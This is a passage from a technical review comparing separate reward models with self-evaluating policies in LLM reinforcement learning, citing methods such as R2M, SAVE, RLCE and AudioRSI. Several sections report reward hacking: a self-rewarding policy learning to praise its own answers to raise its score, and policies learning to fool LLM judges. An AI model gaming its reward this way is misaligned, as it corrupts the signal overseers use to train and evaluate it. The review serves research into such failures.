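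The gains show that a model can get better at judging by training on its own judgements. But the loop has no outside check, so if the policy judges answers by the wrong criteria, it may use the same criteria to evaluate its judgements.

### Separate reward models that keep learning

Two methods from 2026 update a separate reward model during reinforcement learning. Both use the policy's rollouts, and neither needs new labels.

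*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called R2M. An ordinary reward model takes only the text of an answer as input, while R2M also uses the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes that text. These change as the policy trains, so they carry information about how it has changed. A small attention module combines them with the reward model's own representation of the answer. That representation has all the weight at first, and some of the weight gradually shifts to the hidden states.

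After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains on them as a preference pair. Only the attention module and the final scoring layer change, so the update adds little computation. A second term in the loss favours scores that set one answer clearly apart from the rest, so 1, 1, 1 and 4 do better than 1, 2, 3 and 4. This term standardises the scores first, so multiplying them all by ten makes no difference.

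Huang and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO and compared several treatments of the same 8-billion-parameter reward model. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 15.5% | 22.9% |
| Frozen | 22.7% | 29.5% |
| Given more preference data first | 22.9% | 31.5% |
| Scoring layer updated during training | 23.5% | 32.0% |
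| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% |

Updating only the scoring layer helped a little here but made the policy much worse at another task, summarising Reddit posts. The policy's win rate on that task was 75.2% with a frozen reward model, 67.0% with the updated scoring layer and 81.0% with R2M. A judge that trains on its own rankings can therefore get worse, and the hidden states seem to explain why R2M did better.

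In the Llama run, R2M raised the reward model's accuracy on a preference test set from 72.3% to 78.6%, a large gain without new labels. This shows that the reward model improved in general, but the test used a fixed collection of answers, so it didn't measure whether the model stayed accurate as the policy changed.

SAVE, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, gives the reward model a second output that predicts the average score the current policy will get on a prompt. Training treats answers that score above the prediction as good examples and those below it as bad ones, and pushes the two groups further apart. It also updates the prediction to match the average score of the latest rollouts. SAVE works without the policy's hidden states.

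Suppose the predicted average is 2.0 and four answers score 3.5, 2.2, 1.9 and 0.4. The middle two are too close to the average to count as clearly good or bad, so early in training SAVE learns only from the first and last. The required distance from the average shrinks during training, so the middle two count later. If the answers to a prompt all fall on the same side of the prediction, SAVE skips that prompt. A simpler method that always pairs the highest and lowest scores would have to separate two equally good answers, and so might learn to reward a trivial difference between them.

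SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average score on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, while the simpler method reached 76.1%. A version that used each group's actual average instead of a learned prediction fell to 68.6%, so a small change in the method made the judge much worse.

The same work trained a Qwen3 4B policy with each kind of reward model, with GPT-4.1 mini grading the answers.

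| Reward model | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 31.9% |
| Frozen | 51.7% | 30.2% |
| R2M | 52.0% | 32.6% |
| SAVE | 53.3% | 33.5% |
| SAVE's finished judge, with a fresh policy | 54.2% | 33.9% |

R2M's lead over the frozen model on AlpacaEval was 0.3 points here, compared with 3 to 6 points in Huang and colleagues' own tests. On Qwen2.5 3B, which both groups used, the lead was 1.1 points here and 3.1 in their tests. The smaller gains are probably a better guide to what another team could expect, but this isn't a failed replication, because the two groups used different reward models and graders. Gaps of about a point on AlpacaEval could also be due to chance.

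R2M and SAVE show that a judge can be separate from the policy and still change during training, which weakens one of the main arguments for self-evaluation. A team worried about a frozen judge can keep it separate from the policy and choose how often to update it, which parts to change and what data to use.

### Keeping up with the policy, or just getting better

An updated judge might train a better policy because it keeps up with the policy's changes, or because the extra training made it a better judge. The last row of the SAVE table supports the second explanation, since the best policy came from restarting training with the judge SAVE had finished improving. If the benefit came from the judge and policy changing together, the policy trained alongside the judge should have done better. SAVE also raised the judge's score to 76.5% with the policy frozen, achieving over a third of the full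 gain.

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They kept the weights of their 27-billion-parameter judge fixed but changed everything around it, including the criteria it applied, how it scored them and how the training code combined the scores. Every five steps, a language-model agent checked recent answers and their scores for problems and proposed changes. For example, if the policy had begun inventing statistics, a new criterion might barely lower its overall score, while a separate penalty for unsupported figures would lower it more. The system then scored the same recent answers under the old and new rules, and adopted a change only if it fixed the problem without disrupting scores that were already sound.

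EvoRS helped most with role-play, where the policy plays a character in a conversation. Three language models graded the results. The starting policy scored 60.9, training with a fixed rubric lowered this to 59.9, and EvoRS raised it to 65.7. When Li and colleagues trained a new policy from the first step with the final rules from the EvoRS run, it scored only 60.6. In writing tasks, the same comparison showed a much smaller difference, 56.3 compared with 57.0.

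The conflict may come from what each method changes. SAVE adjusts how a reward model judges quality in general, which is useful to any policy at any stage. EvoRS adds rules against particular faults, and a rule against a fault that appears at step 50 may not help at step 5, or may even distract from more basic problems. If so, general improvements to a judge can be made before the main run, while rules against particular faults have to wait until those faults appear.

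### Losing the fixed yardstick

A rising reward is hard to interpret when the judge is changing, because scores can rise even if the answers stay the same. R2M's loss, for example, trains the judge to raise the scores of answers it already ranks highly. In R2M's runs, the average reward climbed higher than with a frozen reward model, which Huang and colleagues took as a sign of more effective training. They may be right, but the AlpacaEval results are much better evidence, because AlpacaEval's judge didn't change during the run.

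Updating a judge based on its own scores can also make it drift from human preferences, with nothing to correct it, as happened with the SAVE variant that fell to 68.6%. Its developers detected the drop because they tested the variant on benchmarks with fixed labels, and its own rewards might not have shown a problem.

A team can avoid much of this risk by using one judge for training and keeping another measure fixed. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) take this approach with AI agents, leaving the model's weights unchanged and improving the software around it, such as its instructions, tools and memory. Their criteria for diagnosing failures change after each round, but their definition of success on a task does not. They accept a change only if it raises the agent's score on a separate group of tasks by more than a preset margin. With one of their two models,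 the agent's average success rate on new tasks was 53.7%, compared with 49.2% for the best rival method.

In reinforcement learning, the simplest check is to keep a frozen copy of the original reward model and periodically have it rescore a sample of answers. If scores rise steadily under the updated judge but not under the old one, someone should read the answers. The old judge may be wrong, since its mistakes on new kinds of answers are the reason for updating it. Only people can settle which judge is right, and a few hundred human comparisons of the latest answers would cost far less than labelling enough data to retrain the judge.

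Even a fixed judge becomes less reliable when a team repeatedly uses it to choose checkpoints or accept updates, because each choice favours policies that the judge happens to overrate. This effect is much weaker than that of training on the scores directly, but it adds up over many decisions, so the team also needs some human comparisons that it doesn't use for any choice until the run is over.

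## Whether a model can be trusted to grade its own work

A judge separate from the policy can go wrong whether a team freezes it or keeps updating it. When one model does both jobs, the judge may also miss exactly the mistakes that the policy makes, because both come from the same weights. In tests on models from 2023 and 2024, large models could usually pick out their better answers in mathematics, small ones mostly couldn't, and no model could do it for trivia. Two methods from October 2026 get better results by tying the model's judgement to something outside it, such as an answer key or the recording that a question is about.

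### What a self-judging policy needs

A common argument for self-evaluation is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity that they could measure, the *generation-verification gap*. The policy writes many answers to a prompt, judges them and discards those it scores poorly. The gap is the average quality of the remaining answers minus the average quality of all of them:

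$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(x, y) \mid \text{judge accepts } y\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[u(x, y)\big],$$

where $u$ is the true quality of the answer. In mathematics, $u$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the policy solves a problem 60% of the time and, when judging its own answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right and 24 wrong, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. The gap between that share and the original 60% is 9 points. If the policy accepted 90% of both kinds, the share would stay at 60% and the gap would be zero.

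A model can usefully grade its own answers even if it judges less accurately than it answers. Suppose the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, and the judge is right 70% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 63 right ones and 3 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted answers are right. The judge only needs to accept good answers more often than bad ones *to the same prompt*. A judge that scored every answer to an easy problem highly and every answer to a hard one poorly would look accurate across a whole test set, but it couldn't help the policy choose between two answers to the same problem.

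Song and colleagues measured the gap for several generations of Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been trained for chat. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged each answer once. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models and Llama 2 7B had a gap of zero or less with nearly every way of judging, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models did better. With the most reliable ways of judging, the gap grew steadily with the amount of pretraining computation, after the team adjusted for how much room each model had left to improve.

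Increasing model size didn't help on every task. The table shows results for Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The gaps are in percentage points, and the trivia column gives the range over two ways of filtering the answers.

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.87% | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.62% | 0.04 |
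| 7B | 29.09% | −0.05 to 0.79 | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| 72B | 41.45% | −0.05 to 0.28 | 8.82% | 16.99 |

The trivia result makes sense, because a model that hasn't learned who won an election can't recognise the winner's name any better than it can produce it. The sudoku result is more surprising, because checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in. The largest model nearly tripled its accuracy by discarding the grids it judged wrong, but the smaller ones couldn't apply the rules well enough to benefit. Song and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained many examples of mathematics being checked and very little sudoku. If so, self-evaluation may work poorly even on some tasks that are easy to check in principle.

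These models are old, and a current model with 7 billion parameters would probably succeed in some places where Llama 2 failed. The trivia result is less likely to depend on the model's age, because it comes from facts the model never learned.

When the gap is zero, training a model on the scores it gives itself can still raise those scores. This probably happened in Zhou's experiment, where a model marked more and more of its own mathematics answers as correct without getting more of them right.

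### Why the gains fade

Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle, training each model on the answers it had accepted and then having it write and judge new ones. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The gap seems to fade because the judge accepts the same kinds of wrong answer every time. The first round removes all the wrong answers the judge can catch, which leaves none for the second to remove. If the judge's mistakes were instead independent from round to round, a second round in the earlier example would raise the share of right answers from 69% to 77%, and later rounds would raise it further.

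The models' answers also became less varied. After self-training, a model was more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. It had apparently stopped producing some rare correct answers that it couldn't identify as correct.

Combining different kinds of verdict widened the gap a little. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, three ways of judging gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points each, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave 3.65. The verdicts all came from one model, but their mistakes only partly overlapped. A stronger judge also widened the gap, while having the same judge grade a stronger policy narrowed it, because a stronger policy's mistakes are harder to spot.

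A model can sometimes improve without judging its own answers. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a model with 3 billion parameters wrote its own problems and tried to solve them. Checking a sum is about as hard as working it out, so for arithmetic and algebra the training code rewarded whichever answer came up most often. For programming, where tests are easier to write than solutions, the model wrote five tests for each problem, and its reward was the share of them that its solution passed.

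Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on multiplication, from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations, and from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming. But a reward for formatting alone raised accuracy on linear equations to 55.3%, so over two-thirds of that gain had little to do with better algebra. Rewarding the most common answer also means that if the model makes the same mistake in five attempts out of eight, it trains itself to make that mistake more often.

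### Self-preference and shared mistakes

A strong model often prefers its own answers because they are better, so how often it picks them is a poor measure of bias. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. If people comparing the same pairs pick the judge's answers 60 times, the extra 10 are an estimate of self-preference, though the gap may also arise because people's tastes differ from the judge's.

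Questions with known answers give a cleaner test. Researchers can take only the pairs where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other model's is right, then count how often the judge picks its own. They also need to compare the result with an unrelated judge's choices on the same pairs, because some wrong answers mislead other judges too.

Two different faults can produce the same score when a model grades its own answers. The model may favor its own writing style, or it may repeat the error that led to the wrong answer. Rewriting the answers in another model's words would help distinguish these faults, because it should reduce the effect of style but not of the error. Either fault could distort the rewards in training, but instructions to ignore style can't correct the error.

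Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who tested 20 models and found that more capable models did not show less self-preference, and some showed more. This weakens the hope that better models will become fair judges of themselves, although it doesn't mean that their judgements get worse overall.

Self-preference can be small. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) compared judges trained to have different characters and found that they only slightly favoured stories by models of their own character or family. But a judge's character did change the scores it gave to identical stories. Training can change a policy's character, so a policy that grades its own work may score the same answer differently as training proceeds.

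Studies of self-preference usually compare a model's answers with those of other models. In self-evaluation during training, the policy writes every answer in a group, so a general preference for its own work raises all the scores by about the same amount. The danger is that it prefers whichever answer in the group is most typical of it. If seven answers explain a proof in the policy's usual way and the eighth finds a better argument in an unfamiliar form, a biased judge could give the eighth a lower score than it deserves. Training would then make the policy more predictable. Song and colleagues saw variety shrink in this way, though their experiment doesn't show that self-preference caused it.

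### What a generous judge can and can't do

GRPO only compares rollouts with one another, so a policy that sets its own rewards would not reinforce any rollout by giving them all full marks. The table shows some possible scores out of 10 for the same four rollouts.

| Judge's behaviour | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5, 6, 7, 6 | −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 |
| Three points more generous | 8, 9, 10, 9 | −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 |
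| Four points more generous, up to the maximum | 9, 10, 10, 10 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Full marks for everything | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Strict, but swayed by the fourth answer | 5, 6, 7, 9 | −1.18, −0.51, 0.17, 1.52 |

Adding three points to every score changes nothing, but adding four weakens the training signal, because scores are capped at 10 and the best answer now ties with the two middling ones. If every answer gets 10, no training signal is left.

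Models often grade their own work generously, which is a practical problem. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. In a group of 16 answers with fifteen 10s and one 9, the 9 would get an advantage of −3.87, even if the reason for the lower score was trivial.

In the last row, the fourth answer is no better than before, but it now includes something that raises the judge's score, perhaps a line saying the answer is thorough and complete. Its advantage rises from 0 to 1.52. The advantage of the answer that is actually best falls from 1.41 to 0.17, even though its score hasn't changed.

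In the usual set-up, GRPO adjusts the probability of the answer and treats the score as given, so the policy gets no direct reward for rating its answers highly. If the training code also rewarded each rating by its own value, a 10 would always earn more than a 7, and the policy would soon write 10 after any answer. Even without that mistake, the policy can influence its rating through what it writes in the answer, because the answer comes before the rating in the same conversation and a language model's next words depend on the text before them.

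### Sixty runs with no criteria

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, removed almost every outside influence on the rewards. The policy was Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, with its reasoning mode turned off. It trained with GRPO for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, each used once with 16 rollouts. The prompts were mostly about the model itself and covered its personality, welfare and inner life, as well as AI risk and moral dilemmas.

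After each answer, the training code prompted the model to choose a reward for it from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and then used that number as the reward. The rating itself earned a reward only for being a valid number, so the model had no direct incentive to choose a high one. In 30 runs, the model was told in the follow-up question that it was in training and could use this chance to shape itself. In the other 30, it was only asked what reward it would give its answer.

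Even before training, the model tended to rate its own answers highly. Zhong asked it the plainer question after each of 248 answers. It replied with a single number only 71 times, and 42 of those ratings were a 9.

All 60 runs began with the same model and the same prompts in the same order, but each ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed human-like feelings, and others wrote about bliss or love for the universe. One kind expressed loyalty to the Party, and another produced hyphenated word salad. When asked what it was, the original model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. The trained versions gave answers ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Within a run, though, the answers to different questions were mostly consistent with each other.

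Some models learned to praise their own answers. In Zhong's example, the model calls its answer a complete and well-structured draft and gives it "a full Band 10/10", a score above the top of the scale. The fourth answer in the table above shows this kind of self-praise. The judge gave higher scores to answers that happened to include it, so GRPO made them more common without anyone teaching the model to flatter the judge.

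A likely reason for the wide spread is that small chance differences in early scores grew during training. If a few cheerful answers in an early group happen to get a 9 while plainer ones get an 8, the policy becomes more cheerful, and it may then rate cheerful answers higher still. In another run, chance may favour a different trait. With a fixed judge, all 60 policies would at least have been trained against the same scoring standard.

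The experiment can't confirm that explanation because it included no runs with a frozen copy of the model as judge. Zhong describes it as mostly a toy project and notes that most of the design choices went untested. The models' claims about themselves are also hard to interpret. The original model always denied being conscious or having feelings, while many trained versions said they were or did, with a few claiming to suffer. But many of them answered yes to almost any question, so Zhong also looked separately at the models that didn't.

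The runs tested self-evaluation under very poor conditions. The model was tiny, it had no grading criteria, and many of the prompts had no right answer, so the judge had little real difference in quality to detect. A larger model with a rubric might get different results, but the runs do show that subtracting the group average is not enough to keep self-given rewards tied to the quality of the answers.

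### Judging from the evidence

The same family of models was a much better judge when it had something to check. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to interpret people's behaviour, using no human labels in the rewards. In one baseline, the policy judged its own answers directly. The paper's method, RLCE, uses a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge, so the judge has no more knowledge than the policy had at the start of training.

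RLCE has the frozen copy check evidence for each answer instead of choosing an answer directly. Suppose a speaker in a video says "nice job", and the policy's rollouts are split between praise and sarcasm. For each reading, the frozen copy writes a set of claims about the clip that would favour that reading over the other, such as that the speaker's tone clashes with the words. It then checks every claim against the clip. An answer's score is the share of claims in its favour that hold minus the share of claims against it that hold. If three of four claims for sarcasm hold and one of four for praise does, sarcasm scores $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ and praise scores −0.5. Every rollout that answered sarcasm gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

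The training code merges identical answers before scoring them, so common answers have no advantage over rare ones. As the policy's answers change, the frozen copy writes new tests for them. The table gives averages over three training runs. The benchmarks test how well a model recognises sentiment (MOSEI), humour (UR-FUNNY), intentions (IntentQA) and users' preferences (PrefEval).

| Source of the reward | IntentQA | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | PrefEval |
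|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.25 | 64.86 | 63.11 | 44.72 |
| Agreement among the policy's answers | 56.77 | 66.84 | 59.86 | 41.37 |
| The policy's own judgement | 57.33 | 67.35 | 60.44 | 46.73 |
| Fixed rubrics | 55.60 | 65.03 | 64.72 | 56.45 |
| RLCE | 58.48 | 70.93 | 69.46 | 75.38 |

Direct self-judgement raised scores by 2 to 2.5 points on three benchmarks and lowered them by 2.7 on humour. The benchmark questions have right answers, so a judge has more to check against than it did with Zhong's prompts. But RLCE beat direct self-judgement on all four benchmarks, by nearly 29 points on PrefEval. A language model graded PrefEval and IntentQA, so some of the gain there could reflect the grader's biases. The other two use human labels, and RLCE led on those by 3.6 and 9.0 points.

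The improvement came from giving the judge smaller questions whose answers were in the clip or text, and didn't require a more capable judge. Such tests are harder for a policy to game than a request for an overall opinion, because they are about the clip rather than the policy's answer. The frozen copy can still misread the clip, and if it consistently mistakes nervous laughter for amusement, all of its tests may share the error.

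### Adding an answer key

*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses self-judgement for only part of the reward. Its policy, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, receives a recording and reasons before choosing one of four answers. A program checks the answer against a key. A copy of the policy then receives the same recording and compares the reasoning in each pair of rollouts, awarding 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A rollout's total reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus its average result against the others in its group, plus a small reward for passing a format check.

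The example below uses four invented rollouts and leaves out the format check. *AudioRSI* subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Judge's score | Advantage from judge alone | Total with answer key | Advantage from total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, careful reasoning | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, lucky guess | 0.33 | −0.17 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
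| Wrong, but persuasive | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Wrong, careless | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

With the judge alone, training would favour the persuasive wrong answer over the lucky right one. Adding the answer key reverses that preference, while the judge still separates careful reasoning from a guess. Because the judge can add no more than 1 point, a wrong answer can at best tie with a right one in the same group.

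That protection disappears when every rollout in a group is wrong. The answer key then gives them all 0, so the judge's scores alone determine which wrong answer is reinforced. This will happen most on the hardest questions, where the judge is least likely to detect errors. Giving the judge the recording offers some protection, because it may then reject a claim that a dog barked when the recording has no dog in it.

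The judge in *AudioRSI* is a frozen copy of the model. Every 200 steps, the training code replaces it with the current policy if the policy's accuracy on a batch of training questions hasn't fallen. This test catches a decline in the policy's answers but not in its judging. Fan and colleagues assume that a model that reasons better will judge reasoning better. They also ran a small double-blind check, in which the model's judgements agreed with people's.

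On MMAU test-mini, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about audio, the policy scored 76.1%, while an otherwise similar system trained on the same data without self-judgement scored 74.6%. That lead of 15 questions could be chance. The lead was 3.1 points on a second benchmark and 0.4 on a third. Another system, trained only on the answer key, has a reported score of 75.8% on MMAU test-mini. Self-judgement may well have helped, but training on the answer key alone could provide most of the improvement over the original model's 71.5%.

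Regular updates to the judge seem to have mattered. At every checkpoint in the second half of training, the policy outperformed one trained with a frozen external judge. The two judges differed in their weights as well as in whether those weights were updated, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of updating. But when Fan and colleagues replaced the self-judge less often, most of the gain disappeared.

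### What an outside check corrects

An answer key corrects the policy's answers directly, regardless of the judge's scores. URPO's preference data correct the judge, using answers whose ranking is already known. Kimi K2's rubrics offer less protection because they specify what the judge should look for, but the judge still determines whether an answer meets them. For example, a rule against self-praise would have ruled out Zhong's "Band 10/10" answers if the judge had applied it.

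None of these checks covers everything the policy writes. An answer key, for example, is no use for grading an essay or a letter of condolence. Zhong's set-up would be a cheap way to learn more about which protections matter. Repeating the same 60 runs with a frozen copy as judge would show how much of the drift came from letting the judge change, and another 60 with a short rubric would show how much came from giving the judge no criteria.

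## Where a separate reward model still adds value

Many tasks have no answer key or recording that could correct a self-judging policy, so a second model may be the only outside check. A separate reward model is most clearly useful for narrow checks that run very often, for choosing among finished answers, and for measuring progress when the rewards come from somewhere else. The case is weaker for small policies, which can judge themselves surprisingly well with a good rubric. It is unsettled for matters of taste, because the best experiment did not include a self-judging policy for comparison.

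### Policies too weak to judge

A policy that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones learns little from its own scores. URPO's policy did no better than guessing on misleading pairs when it trained without preference data. A stronger separate judge may not help much. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, against frozen judges that had no answer key and were nearly all at least as large as the policy. Accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings, even though the judges accepted more and more answers.

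Judges that were good at separating right answers from wrong ones were harder to fool, as were larger judges compared with smaller ones from the same model family. Any judge had little room to improve the policies here, since training on the answer key itself raised the larger policy's accuracy by only 5.4 points and didn't detectably raise the smaller one's.

Agnihotri and Kapoor improved a small policy using a frozen judge, but the judge was far larger than the policy. They can't rule out that much of the benefit came from a strong judge teaching a weak policy. That possibility is a problem for their claims about calibration, but a team with a weak policy would still welcome the improvement.

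In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters judged its own answers to medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The method works backwards through the judge's calculation to estimate how much each token contributed to the verdict, then rewards the tokens individually. The table compares self-judging with larger judges on four benchmarks.

| Judge during training | ResearchQA | HealthBench | RaR-Science | RaR-Medicine |
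|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 41.2 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 27.7 |
| The 1.5B policy itself | 55.0 | 44.5 | 43.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.6 | 45.3 | 43.1 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8 | 43.7 | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 55.4 | 45.9 | 43.5 | 36.3 |

The self-judging policy scored on average only 0.7 points lower than the policy with the 30-billion-parameter judge. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also graded the final answers, which if anything should have favoured the policy with the larger judge.

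The rubrics probably explain why such a small judge was good enough. A model can check whether an answer mentions that iron tablets can cause nausea without knowing any medicine, because the rubric supplies that knowledge. A weak policy can therefore grade itself when each question has a detailed rubric. Without such rubrics, it probably needs a stronger judge, and even that may not be enough.

### Narrow checks that run thousands of times

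Kimi K2 judges its own answers on open-ended tasks, but Moonshot trained a separate judge for one narrow task, detecting sentences that make a factual claim without evidence in the context the policy was given. The judge's verdicts serve as a reward. Moonshot took the idea from FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether answers are supported by a supplied document.

Suppose the policy summarises a contract in 12 sentences, one of which mentions a cancellation fee that isn't in the contract. A judge that compares whole summaries might still prefer this one because it is clear and covers everything. A sentence-level judge checks each sentence separately, so it can mark down the one with the invented fee.

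An update with 128 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt and 12 sentences per rollout needs 12,288 checks. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for every token, so a one-billion-parameter judge would need roughly a thirtieth of the computation. Moonshot doesn't give its judge's size, but a question this simple shouldn't need a trillion-parameter model.

*Kimi K2* reports that the model scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, compared with 86.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.3 for DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot modelled its judge on that benchmark's method, so the score may overstate the model's performance, but Kimi K2 also came first or second on two other tests of unsupported claims. Moonshot did not do a run without the judge, so the judge's contribution is unknown.

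The controlled evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who trained a better policy with a small probe than with a written judge almost five times its size. They also measured how closely the judges agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on fixed answers, where 1 is perfect agreement. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.443 when it wrote its verdicts, and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.609. A probe on the smaller model's internal state scored 0.835, and 0.805 when trained on only 100 labelled questions.

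A supporter of self-evaluation could argue from this result that the small model already had the information it needed to judge, but its written verdict didn't reflect it. A probe on the policy's own internal state might then work just as well. The closest test used a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model of the same family and size as the policy. The policy trained with that probe scored 0.588, about level with the one trained with the 8-billion-parameter written judge (0.594) but below the one trained with the probe on the smaller model (0.643).

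That probe read a frozen model. If it read the current policy, the internal state would shift with every update, and the team would probably have to keep refitting the probe. For narrow checks, a separate model is useful mainly because it takes little compute and stays fixed as the policy changes, even if it is no better a judge than the policy.

### A taste the policy lacks

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model for fiction built at Alibaba. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Gemini 2.5 Pro then analysed each pair twice, with the continuations in either order, and the team kept about 1,400 analyses that matched the screenwriters' verdict both times. The team trained the reward model on these analyses with supervised fine-tuning, then used GRPO to train it on the remaining human-labelled pairs and on extra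 pairs where several language models agreed.

The team tested the judges on 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters.

| Judge | Agreement with screenwriters |
|---|---|
| Trained generative model, 32B | 68.3% |
| Trained generative model, 7B | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Trained scalar model, 32B | 54.1% |

With 500 pairs, each figure could be off by about 4 points either way, so the scalar model may have been no better than random guessing. The small trained judge's lead over Claude could also be due to chance, but the large one's lead is more convincing.

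Training with the 32-billion-parameter judge also improved the policy's stories. The policy was a 72-billion-parameter model with extra pretraining on stories. On 300 new prompts, people preferred its stories to the SFT version's in 72.4% of comparisons and preferred the SFT version's in 17.5%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, its stories won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%. They also won 62.7% of comparisons with stories from a policy trained the same way but with the scalar model as judge.

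These gains came despite a crude reward. For each group of stories, the training code picked one at random as a reference, then gave each of the others +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. If the reference was the best story in the group, all the others got −1, and the policy learned nothing about which of them were better.

However, Li and colleagues didn't test a policy that judged itself. Their policy was more than twice the judge's size and had been trained on about 30 billion tokens of fiction. They could have trained it to judge using the same screenwriters' choices, as URPO does with its preference data. The taste came from the screenwriters, and the experiment doesn't show that a separate network was the best way to learn it. Much of the judge's training data also came from language models, so it isn't clear how much the human labels contributed.

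The best evidence for self-evaluation in this area is Kimi K2's creative-writing score on Arena-Hard v2. But a language model grades that benchmark, and a policy can score well by fooling it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that had learned to fool language-model judges won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same benchmark. For fiction, I would put more weight on the judgments of a few hundred human readers than on either score, and so far only the separate reward model has that kind of support.

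### Choosing answers and filtering data

A reward model can still be useful after training ends, as the judge in *best-of-n* selection. The policy writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality out of 100 | 61 | 48 | 74 | 55 | 68 | 58 | 52 | 64 |
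| Reward model's score | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The average quality is 60. The reward model picks E, worth 68, instead of C, worth 74, so it gains 8 points over the average, while a perfect judge would gain 14.

There is a simple formula for the average gain if quality and scores both follow normal distributions. Let $\bar q$ be the average quality, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\rho$ the correlation between score and quality. The expected quality of the selected answer is

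$$\bar q + \rho\, c_n\, \sigma,$$

where $c_n$ is how many standard deviations the best of $n$ random draws lies above the average. For eight answers, $c_8 \approx 1.42$. With an average of 60, a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.7, the selected answer is worth about 70.

The formula also predicts diminishing returns. Since $c_4 \approx 1.03$ and $c_{40} \approx 2.16$, writing ten times as many answers should roughly double the gain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, where selection raised scores on medical and scientific questions by an average of 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 with 40. But their judges could read the rubrics that the final grader used. A judge serving real users usually has no rubric, so gains in practice may well be smaller.

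Judging unfinished answers is harder. The same team had a judge score partial answers and keep the most promising ones for the policy to continue. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score on medical questions from 26.4 to 52.3. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, though, the method did worse than writing a single answer, for every judge and every number of continuations tested.

Small reward models can be very good at choosing among finished answers. When Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2 in mid-2025, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork had the top score, 84.1, compared with 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5 for Claude Opus 4. Gemini was still well ahead on mathematics, 89.8 to 77.6. A service that generates eight answers to every question could use a small model like this to choose one without paying for a large model to evaluate all eight.

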